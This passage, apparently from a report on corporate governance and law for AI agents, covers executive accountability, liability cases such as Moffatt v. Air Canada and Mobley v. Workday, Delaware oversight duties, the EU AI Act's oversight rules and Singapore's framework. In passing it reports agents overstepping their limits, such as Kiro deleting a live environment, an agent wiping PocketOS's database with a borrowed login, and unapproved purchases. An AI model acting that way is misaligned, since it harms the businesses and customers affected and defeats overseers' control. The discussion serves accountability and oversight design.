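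In 2023, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority used the regime to fine Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a technology failure. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many then couldn't use their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed the system's supplier properly. A regulator could similarly ask an executive who buys agents from a vendor what they did to check the vendor's assurances.

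### The case for naming one executive

Neither regime covers a chain of shops, but any company could make one executive responsible for what its agents do. The best reason to do so is that agents act across departments, as in the heater case. An executive responsible for the whole plan would have an incentive to set a combined limit, but would need the authority to impose it. Employees would also know whom to call when an agent misbehaves.

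The main objection is that this executive may not really control the agents, a problem Knight's certificate illustrates. Before signing it, the chief executive received a report in which eight senior employees certified their own parts. All eight believed that Knight complied with the rule. The report and the certificate contained similar drafting errors, and the certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The chief executive didn't notice. The chief executive did know that the written description of the controls was unfinished. It omitted the trading desk that had lost $7.5 million five months earlier.

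Had the certificate been worded correctly, the chief executive would have signed it just as sincerely, and the eighth server would still have run Power Peg in August. The chief executive's signature relied on eight others, which were only as reliable as the tests behind them, and nobody had tested what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The case shows that an executive can certify controls in good faith without learning that an important one is missing, though it can't show how many other failures the rule prevented.

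An agent makes the executive's position even harder, because another company usually built the model and may change it. Britain's reasonable steps test offers some protection to an executive who has no budget for monitoring and no power to stop a profitable agent, because the standard is what could fairly be expected of a person in that position. But if the executive escapes blame because they had no power, the company again has nobody accountable for the agent.

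The objection is a good reason not to name a powerless executive, but a weak reason to name nobody. If nobody has enough control over the agents to answer for them, the company has given the agents too much access. The person it names should be able to refuse an agent access to a system, pay for reviewers and switch any agent off without asking the department that benefits from it. The company should also record the responsibilities of people lower down. Brokers already have a version of this. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page lists a notice on a requirement to register people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms. A company could likewise record who wrote each agent's instructions and who granted its permissions.

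A yearly certificate could be worth having if it reported test results instead of the chief executive's beliefs. FINRA expects brokers to test their market access controls periodically and to base the chief executive's certificate on the results. For AI agents, the executive might certify that staff had stopped the purchasing agent halfway through a task in May, that stopping it took four minutes from the first alert, and that two orders had already gone to suppliers. Directors, who have their own legal duties to oversee the company, could ask whether four minutes was fast enough and what had happened to the two orders.

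## Courts and directors: who answers for what an agent does

A company can choose which executive answers for its agents, but a court decides who pays when an agent harms a customer, a supplier or a job applicant. Courts have ruled on very few cases about AI agents, so most of what companies know comes from cases about a chatbot and a hiring tool, and from older law about software that places orders. These fairly consistently suggest that the company that used the software is liable, and sometimes the vendor as well. Directors and officers rarely have to pay personally.

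### A chatbot's promise of a refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and claimed the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, set out on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, didn't allow claims after travel.

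In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". News reports later attributed the separate-entity claim to Air Canada, but it was Rivers's paraphrase. The airline's actual argument was broader, since it would also have freed the airline from liability for the mistakes of human staff.

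Rivers found that Air Canada had a duty to take reasonable care that the information it gave customers was accurate. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it made no difference whether the wrong information came from the chatbot or an ordinary page. Customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

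The ruling has little formal authority. The tribunal handles small claims and isn't a court, and Rivers decided the case from documents without a hearing. An employee represented Air Canada and didn't supply the contract terms that the airline relied on. The legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The arithmetic also seems to contain two $10 errors, both in the airline's favour. But the result was only a small step beyond earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools, according to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

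Air Canada lost because it hadn't taken reasonable care, but it remains unclear how much care would have been enough. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that had tested its chatbot on refund questions and kept the results could at least have argued that it took reasonable care. That defence is much less useful when an agent places an order, because a company usually has to honour its contracts however careful it was.

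### When an agent buys something it shouldn't

Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. The act lets software form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what the software did. A supplier therefore doesn't have to show that anyone at the buyer's company approved an order.

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, usually leads to the same result. An employee can commit a company mainly when the company has given the employee permission (actual authority) or has acted in a way that led the other side reasonably to believe so (apparent authority). The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, and an order it places is normally the company's own.

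Suppose the chain's purchasing software fails to apply the $200,000 limit, and the agent orders 6,000 heaters at $45 each, for a total of $270,000. The supplier receives the order through the usual channel at the agreed price and doesn't know about the limit. If a human buyer had sent the order, the chain would probably have to honour it because the buyer had apparent authority. The supplier's case is at least as good when the order comes from the chain's own software. The limit doesn't protect the chain from the supplier, though somebody inside the chain still has to explain why it failed.

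The answer could change if the supplier knew about the limit, or if the order was an obvious mistake, such as one for 6 million heaters. Singapore's highest court decided a similar case in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Trading programs had exchanged two cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the court held that the platform had no right to reverse the trades, as it had done. To decide whether the side that profited had known of the other's mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the program, because the program could only follow his rules.

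That test is hard to apply to an AI agent, since nobody writes its steps in advance. If the supplier also used an agent, and that agent noted in its log that the heater order looked like a mistake but accepted it anyway, a court would have to decide whether the supplier "knew". The log would be the best evidence, so an audit trail can hurt a company's case as well as help it.

A company can also make an unauthorised purchase binding by what it does afterwards, such as accepting the goods. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the shop agent from Project Vend ordered live fish when it ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal. Whoever was responsible for that machine would have found it hard to refuse the bill after putting the fish in a tank. Staying silent after learning of an order can have the same effect, which is another reason for someone to read the agent's record promptly.

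The cheapest protection is to tell suppliers about the limit. The chain could write into its supply contracts that an order above $200,000 is binding only when a named person confirms it. A supplier that shipped $270,000 of heaters without that confirmation could no longer claim to have reasonably relied on the order.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. The law, AB 316 (section 1714.46 of the Civil Code), applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. That includes the model's developer, a firm that builds an agent on the model and the company that deploys the agent.

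No one is known to have won a case using the defence that the ban removed. The California Senate Rules Committee acknowledged this in *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators that gives *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt and includes the misattributed quotation. Business groups accepted the bill's purpose but worried that judges might read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system's behaviour, including evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to protect arguments about causation and foreseeability.

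The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted. Plaintiffs still have to prove their case, and a company keeps most of its usual defences. The table applies the law to an invented lawsuit in which a car-rental firm sues its software supplier after an agent deletes the firm's bookings.

| The software supplier's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to delete the data by itself, so we aren't responsible | No |
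| The rental firm had already lost those bookings for another reason | Yes |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen that the agent would use a login from an unrelated file | Yes |
| The hosting company was partly at fault because it deleted the backups too | Yes |

A firm's argument that it could not have foreseen what its agent would do is close to the banned argument that the agent acted independently, because an agent's independence is often why nobody predicted its actions. Judges will have to separate the two. The foresight argument should also get weaker over time. A small firm might have made it convincingly before PocketOS lost its database in April 2026, but a firm that now gives an agent the same kind of access has had a public warning.

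Blaming the hosting company may protect a software supplier less than it appears to. In California, a plaintiff can generally collect its full financial loss from any one defendant who was at fault, and that defendant then has to recover the others' shares from them. If a court assigned 60% of a $100,000 loss to the host and 40% to the supplier, the supplier might still have to pay the full $100,000 and pursue the host for $60,000.

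Connecticut adopted a similar rule for employment. Since 1 October 2026, an employer there can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing but doesn't have to. That seems a sensible compromise, since guaranteeing protection to any company that had run a test would encourage companies to choose easy tests.

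### Workday and the liability of vendors

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday software to handle applications. He alleges that all of them turned him down. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

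In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Workday argued that federal discrimination laws didn't cover it because it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. Those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer, so Workday could be liable for how it rejected applicants if its customers had given it that job, as Mobley alleged. Lin also saw no basis in the law for treating software differently from a person.

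Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, apparently nobody would be.

A vendor isn't liable merely because its product is involved. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) quotes Lin's example of an email program that is not an agent because it delivers rejection letters but plays no part in deciding whom to reject. By the same reasoning, a vendor that supplies only a connector to the staffing system should not be liable, while one whose software ranks the applicants may be.

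The usual definition of an agent also requires the employer to have some control over it, which is hard to establish when the employer can't see how the vendor's software reaches its results. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*, in the Stanford Law Review, argues that employers keep enough control because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. The argument is persuasive, but it should worry employers, because a company with all those powers will struggle to convince a court that only the vendor was responsible.

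In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a nationwide age-discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let applicants from outside California use that state's discrimination law, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. Workday had argued that it couldn't be liable under that law if its customers weren't. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Lin rejected this because a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own conduct.

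On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that its customers choose which features to turn on and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says that for most of the 15,000 applicants, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

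Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This proves little, since most job applications end in rejection or silence. A comparison of rejection rates by age would be more useful, but the plaintiffs' expert couldn't make one because the data contained no ages. If the employers had recorded which applicants the software scored and how, the two sides would have less to dispute.

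Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, and the age claim has a weakness unrelated to AI. It alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice excluded older people disproportionately, whether or not anyone intended it. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, as Workday argued in a filing reported by HR Dive. Lin's court has taken the opposite view, but a higher court could overrule it.

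Employers would still be responsible if the vendor were liable. Lin wrote that they can't avoid responsibility by handing hiring to a third party. The court has also ordered Workday to produce its customer list. *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, by the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell, warns that employers could face claims themselves and then disputes with Workday over who pays.

The *Mobley* theory is unlikely to help companies with other kinds of agents, because it depends on the words "any agent" in discrimination law. If a vendor's purchasing agent places a bad order, the customer's claim against the vendor depends mainly on their contract, and software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a chain that pays $60,000 a year for an agent could recover at most about $60,000 of a $270,000 mistake. Companies should negotiate the cap before the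 agent can buy anything.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

About two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), so Delaware law governs what their directors owe the company, wherever it operates. Most of these companies have used a Delaware provision that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness. It doesn't protect directors who act in bad faith, so shareholders who want directors to pay for poor oversight have to prove bad faith.

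The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after employees allegedly made illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings such problems to their attention. Delaware's supreme court later confirmed that directors can breach this duty by having no reporting system at all or by consciously failing to monitor the one they have. Matera (2026) writes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that the doctrine has always been built around information.

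*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned a board that had no system for monitoring food safety. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria for years, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report such results. Blue Bell argued that it had followed the food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and the board had made no effort to monitor it.

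In 2023, a judge extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company. Shareholders of McDonald's alleged that its global head of staffing had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. The judge held that officers must watch for warnings within their own areas and report them upwards. He later dismissed the claim against the directors, who had responded to the problem, even though their response hadn't prevented the harm. An executive in charge of a company's agents would therefore have a legal duty to watch for warnings about them and report those warnings upwards.

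### Why these claims usually fail

The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest kind of claim to win in corporate law. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf and usually have to convince a judge that the directors acted in bad faith before they can question witnesses. They work mostly from board minutes and other formal records, and in 2025 Delaware further limited which records they can get. Neither a terrible outcome nor a reporting system that worked badly is enough to show bad faith.

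Delaware judges have also been reluctant to apply the duty to business risks that don't involve breaking the law. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds suffered one of the worst cyberattacks on record. Shareholders sued, alleging that a board committee had received a warning about cybersecurity and then failed to report to the full board for about two years. In 2022 the judge found this oversight poor but dismissed the case because the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors acted in bad faith or that the company broke the law.

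Nearly three decades later, Meta's shareholders brought to trial what may have been the first such claim against a public company's director. They sought $8 billion from Meta's directors and officers over the company's handling of privacy, as Shiman (2026) recounts on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog. The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled the next day.

Some recent cases have gone better for plaintiffs. In September 2025, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss oversight claims involving the drug maker Teligent, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). Cadwalader's *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability* explains that the same court, in a case about the estate agency eXp, held that the duty of oversight may include investigating sexual misconduct. Neither case was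 about AI, and Delaware's courts don't yet seem to have ruled on directors' oversight of AI agents.

### What would count as ignoring a warning

The table applies these precedents to a company that lets an agent set pay, as Andon Labs did at its shop in San Francisco. The situations are invented, and the last column is a prediction.

| What the agent did | What the directors did | Likely result of a claim against them |
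|---|---|---|
| Offered women less than men for the same job | Ordered a correction and checked the new offers at their next meeting | Fails, even if the agent does it again |
| Offered women less, and three reports reached the board | Took no action while the agent went on setting pay | May survive, because they knew and did nothing |
| Offered women less, and the complaints stayed in the staffing department | Had never asked for reports on whether agents broke the law | May survive if staffing is central to the business, as in a recruitment firm |
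| Placed the $180,000 heater order | Never heard about it | Fails, because the order was legal |

Directors may not recognise an incident as a warning about agents if the company records it as "user error", as Amazon did after Kiro deleted a live environment. *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) notes that a company may also be unable to tell why a model behaved as it did, which complicates monitoring. Directors can still respond without an explanation, for example by taking away an agent's power to set pay until someone finds the reason.

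In IBM's survey of Europe and the Middle East, companies escalated AI incidents to boards or top executives far more often than they changed policies as a result. Some of those incidents surely required no policy change, but if an agent had broken the law, minutes that recorded the incident and no response would be valuable evidence for shareholders suing the directors.

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that if a company building AI capable of improving itself skips monitoring because it is expensive, the failure is deliberate, so a court could more easily find bad faith. The argument goes too far if it covers every decision to save money, since directors routinely weigh costs and judges rarely second-guess their choices. It is stronger where managers have told the board that an agent may be breaking a particular law and that monitoring would cost $10,000 a month, and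 the board refuses to pay and discusses no alternative.

### Should boards set the limits themselves?

Advisers disagree about how involved directors should be in setting limits on agents. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an opinion article for the World Economic Forum, Sharma wants boards to set these limits directly. Directors would decide what goals an agent pursues and when it must stop for human approval, and they would hold a named executive responsible for the consequences. Sharma imagines a purchasing agent that bargains so hard that it bankrupts a critical supplier. A board that looks only for malfunctions would miss this danger, because the agent would be doing what its owners asked.

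The traditional view is that managers set such limits and the board makes sure they have done it properly. Peregrine and Sorensen (2026), also on Columbia Law School's blog, write that directors' right to rely on management's reports comes from the board's power to delegate daily operations. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026), from the law firm Fenwick, takes a position between the two. It advises boards to adopt a framework that covers risk and accountability for AI, and stresses the duty to monitor where AI is a mission-critical risk.

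Delaware law doesn't require boards to set limits on agents, and directors who set excellent limits could still breach their duty if they never arranged to be told when an agent exceeded one. An agent's actions extend the company's liability, but directors pay only if someone proves bad faith, so Sharma overstates the danger when he writes that those actions extend the board's liability. Shareholders would probably have no claim over the bankrupt supplier in his example, since hard bargaining is usually legal. The bankruptcy would still be a disaster for the company, so a board that did only what the law requires would be doing too little.

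Relying on management fits the law better, but it protects directors only if managers report to them on the right risk. Blue Bell's directors heard regularly from managers about operations but learned nothing about listeria. A report can also lack substance, like the certificate that Knight Capital's chief executive signed. Directors can't keep relying on reassurance once they have good reason to doubt it.

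Boards should probably set a handful of limits themselves and leave the rest to managers. A board can decide that no agent may contact a competitor, write to a public authority under an employee's name or commit more than a certain share of the company's cash. Those actions could break the law or endanger the company, and the rules would rarely need changing. Managers would set the other limits, such as how far an agent may change a product's price, because a board that meets six or eight times a year can't sensibly make those decisions. The board would receive a regular list of every breach, emergency stop and failed test.

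In *Algorithmic Oversight*, a student paper, Singh (2026) suggests a board committee to audit AI, along with legal protection for companies that comply. A separate committee makes sense for a bank or a recruitment firm that depends on agents, but a chain of heater shops could give the job to its existing audit committee.

Any board could afford to try Sharma's most useful idea, a "synthetic subpoena" drill in which managers must defend one of an agent's important decisions as if a court had demanded an explanation. At the heater company, the directors could pick the $180,000 order and ask which forecast the agent had read, who had set its limit, who could have cancelled the order that night and why nobody had seen the order alongside the price rise and the postponed promotion. If managers need three weeks to find the answers, the directors have learned that their reports are missing something,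 and they should record in the minutes what they did about it.

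## Government rules on overseeing agents: the EU, Singapore and allied security agencies

Governments have begun to set out how companies should oversee agents before they do harm. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its oversight rules start only in December 2027 and mostly concern agents that make decisions about people. Singapore's framework for agents and a guide from six security agencies in five allied countries cover much more of what business agents do, but both are voluntary.

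### How the EU decides what is high-risk

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets its heaviest duties for companies that provide or use systems it classes as high-risk. Some duties apply to the provider, which builds a system or sells it under its own name, and others to the deployer, which uses it. Providers outside the EU must comply if they sell in the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

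Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must check before sale. Any other system is high-risk only if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and essential services such as credit. Most business agents that the Act covers will fall under Annex III.

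The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat that list as exhaustive. Under that reading, an agent that can spend €10 million a day isn't high-risk unless its purpose is on the list. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Adding a human approval step doesn't take an agent off the list either. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final choice. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that only does a narrow procedural task, prepares material, improves work a person has finished or looks for patterns in past decisions. A system that profiles people doesn't qualify.

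The Commission would also treat linked agents as one system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent extracts work experience from CVs, another scores it and a third ranks the scores, the vendor couldn't avoid the rules by arguing that each agent does only a small part of the job. This is one of the few official rules that cover the combined effect of several agents, which the heater company failed to examine. But it applies only to the purposes in Annex III, so it wouldn't have helped that company.

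### Five company agents

The table sorts five invented agents. The answers for hiring, worker management and credit follow examples in the European Commission's *Employment* and *Essential Services*, two web pages that accompany the draft guidelines. The other two answers are inferences from the same material.

| What the agent does | High-risk? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a shop job | Yes | It only confirms a professional qualification in an official register |
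| Gives the best shifts to the most punctual workers | Yes | It only compiles attendance records that workers entered themselves |
| Scores people who apply for a consumer loan | Yes | It assesses companies' accounts instead of people's finances |
| Orders heaters from approved suppliers | No | It also chooses among self-employed contractors |
| Tracks deliveries and reroutes late ones | No | It also assigns work to drivers according to their past performance |

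A company's agent could easily fall into one of these high-risk categories without the company noticing. The Commission counts tools that find and shortlist individual contractors as recruitment tools. An AI purchasing agent that picks a self-employed electrician for shop repairs may therefore be high-risk, though few purchasing departments would think of this as hiring.

The Commission interprets the Act's high-risk category for credit narrowly. It excludes systems that assess only companies, even if they also check an owner who is backing the company's loan, and software that only monitors existing loans. An agent that sets payment terms for corporate customers is therefore probably not subject to the Act's high-risk duties.

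The high-risk rules would also not cover the heater order, Kiro's deletion of a live environment or the loss of PocketOS's database. They would cover Luna, which hired staff and recommended a dismissal, if its shop were in Europe. They could eventually cover how Mona, the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, manages workers, but not what it buys.

An agent can also be classed as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, which under Annex III includes the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. The amendments of July 2026 narrowed this category. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a system intended only for automation, efficiency or better performance has no safety function. An agent that orders spare parts for a power station would probably not qualify, even though a missing part could contribute to a power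 cut.

This narrow scope can reasonably be defended because the Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that buys too many heaters mostly hurts itself, and its shareholders can deal with the mistake. The defence is weaker in the PocketOS case, where car-rental firms and their customers suffered from a mistake they couldn't have prevented and had to rely on contracts and private claims.

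Two lighter duties still apply to agents outside the high-risk class. Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI that deals directly with people so that it is clear to them that it is AI, unless this is already obvious. That rule is relevant to messages like Mona's to licensing officials. Companies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Act originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but the July amendments dropped that requirement.

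### What providers and deployers have to do

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, spot malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse an output, and stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

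The requirement to reach a safe state calls for more than an off switch. Suppose an agent is rearranging 40 shifts, and a manager stops it after it has removed 20 workers from their shifts but before it has given any of them a new one. The shop will then have no staff on Saturday. To reach a safe state, the software would have to restore the old rota or finish the new one. The provider has to design for this from the start, because a manager can't sort out 20 half-made changes in a hurry.

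Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a company could have someone supervise the agent instead, as long as that person could stop it in time. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

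The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company that deploys an AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Executives should pay particular attention to authority. If a company makes a recruiter responsible for its hiring agent but only the IT department can switch the agent off, it will struggle to show that it has complied. The technology chiefs in IBM's survey who were accountable for systems they didn't fully control were in a similar position to that recruiter.

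The Act doesn't limit how many decisions one person may have to check. Because reviewers' attention declines quickly, a regulator could reasonably decide that the "support" reviewers need includes enough time, but a company can't yet know whether any regulator will.

Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must notify anyone subject to such a system's decisions. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

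Companies must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be far too short for a hiring agent. More than three years into the Workday lawsuit, the two sides were still arguing about which applicants the software had scored. An employer that deletes its logs as soon as the law allows could lose the best evidence in its defence. But data protection law may prevent it from keeping applicants' details indefinitely, so someone has to choose a period and record the reason.

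A company that scores people's credit must also assess the effects on their fundamental rights before it starts scoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for this assessment. Once the template is final, these companies will have to use it and send the results to the authorities.

A deployer that breaks its duties under Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to a handbook by Standard Intelligence. The higher figure applies to large companies, so one with a turnover of €2 billion could face up to €60 million.

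### A delay of sixteen months

The high-risk rules for hiring, worker management and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them less than a month before that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
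| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, cited late technical standards as one of the main reasons. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Providers still have no official standard for "effectively overseen", so they would have had to guess what it means.

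Some high-risk systems may remain exempt even in December 2027, because the Act covers a system that was in use before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly. But a vendor can replace an agent's underlying model every few months without renaming the agent. Each new model can change how the agent behaves, so the exemption may not last long.

In the meantime, hiring and lending agents are still subject to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions with serious effects on people that a machine makes alone. Companies usually respond by having a person confirm each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a 2026 paper on human involvement in AI, points out that the privacy law's wording concerns whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be effective.

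A recruiter who confirms 300 rejections in ten minutes isn't overseeing the decisions, despite taking part in each one. A colleague who compares rejection rates by age each week, and can halt the agent, might protect applicants better without confirming any individual decision. The paper is convincing on this point. But an employer in the EU can't simply replace the recruiter with the colleague, because the privacy law will continue to apply after December 2027. It will probably need both people for hiring.

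### Why agents are hard to fit into the Act

The EU AI Act is based on the assumption that a provider can describe a system's purpose, test it and hand it over with instructions. This is harder with an agent, because its tools depend on which programs the customer connects and its steps depend on the model's output each time it runs.

Suppose the heater company connects its purchasing agent to the staffing system so the agent can check who is free to unload a delivery. The agent finds that two warehouse workers have often been late and gives the job to others. It is now allocating work based on individual behaviour, which is a high-risk use, even though the vendor sold it as a purchasing tool and nobody at the company asked it to judge workers.

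A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties, including the duty to design proper oversight. It isn't clear whether connecting the staffing system would count as such a change. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the chain from developer to user. Until those are published, the company's best legal protection is to give the purchasing agent a list of free time slots instead of the staff records. Applying least privilege in this way would also limit the damage from a mistake.

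Under the EU's draft guidelines, an agent advertised for any business task counts as high-risk unless its vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's advertisements show the agent sorting CVs. Vendors will probably respond by describing their products more narrowly. Buyers should read those descriptions before connecting an agent to their systems, because a customer that uses it for an excluded purpose may become the provider.

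Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 rests on the naive assumptions that overseers can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and that halting an agent or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They are right that many actions, such as emailing a licensing official, can't be reversed. But Article 14 applies its requirements "as appropriate and proportionate", so it doesn't require what isn't feasible. A provider could meet it by having the agent ask for approval before any irreversible step. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a 2026 legal analysis, recommends such prompts along with limits that the customer can adjust.

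The same analysis discusses the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. Article 26 gives the overseer some protection, because a company breaks the law if it assigns someone without the authority or support to do the job. The overseer would still need to have complained in writing, or the company may later insist that it had provided the support.

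*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) also objects that a company could satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose by sending every action to a human reviewer. But the text itself requires *effective* oversight, and a reviewer who has one minute for a six-minute job doesn't provide it. The more realistic danger is that regulators will accept a review queue and signed approvals as proof of compliance because those are easy to inspect.

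Logs have a similar weakness. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a company can meet the duty to keep records with a log that is useless for judging oversight. For example, a log might show that an agent rejected an applicant at 14:03 and a recruiter confirmed the rejection at 14:04. A regulator couldn't tell from this whether the recruiter had seen the applicant's CV or only a score. The company should also record what was on the recruiter's screen.

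EU officials are still at an early stage with agents. Uuk reports that a forum that advises the Commission discussed them in November 2026 as one possible topic for future work. The EU's AI Office has sole responsibility for systems whose model and software come from the same company or group, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, whereas national authorities will supervise most others. Different regulators could therefore oversee a model developer's hiring agent and a competitor's agent built on the same model.

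### Singapore's framework

Singapore wrote its guidance specifically for agents. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced it at Davos on 22 January and called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). It covers agents that companies build or buy. It is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

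Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises the framework's four parts. In the first, a company assesses the risks and limits the agent's powers before deployment. It decides whether the task suits an agent, which tools and data the agent may use, and how much it may do alone. The heater company had set limits for each system, so a company could follow this part carefully and still get the same result.

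The next part keeps people accountable by having the company name who is responsible and set checkpoints where a person must approve significant or irreversible actions. A buyer would probably have seen the heater order at such a checkpoint. But the company has to decide what counts as significant. A chain that spends $500 million a year on stock might call a $180,000 order routine, and a manager who wants fewer interruptions will be tempted to raise the threshold for approval.

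Checkpoints also depend on the people who staff them, who may trust an automated system too much. Fintech News Singapore reports that Singapore's regulator names this automation bias as a risk, especially with systems that have been reliable in the past.

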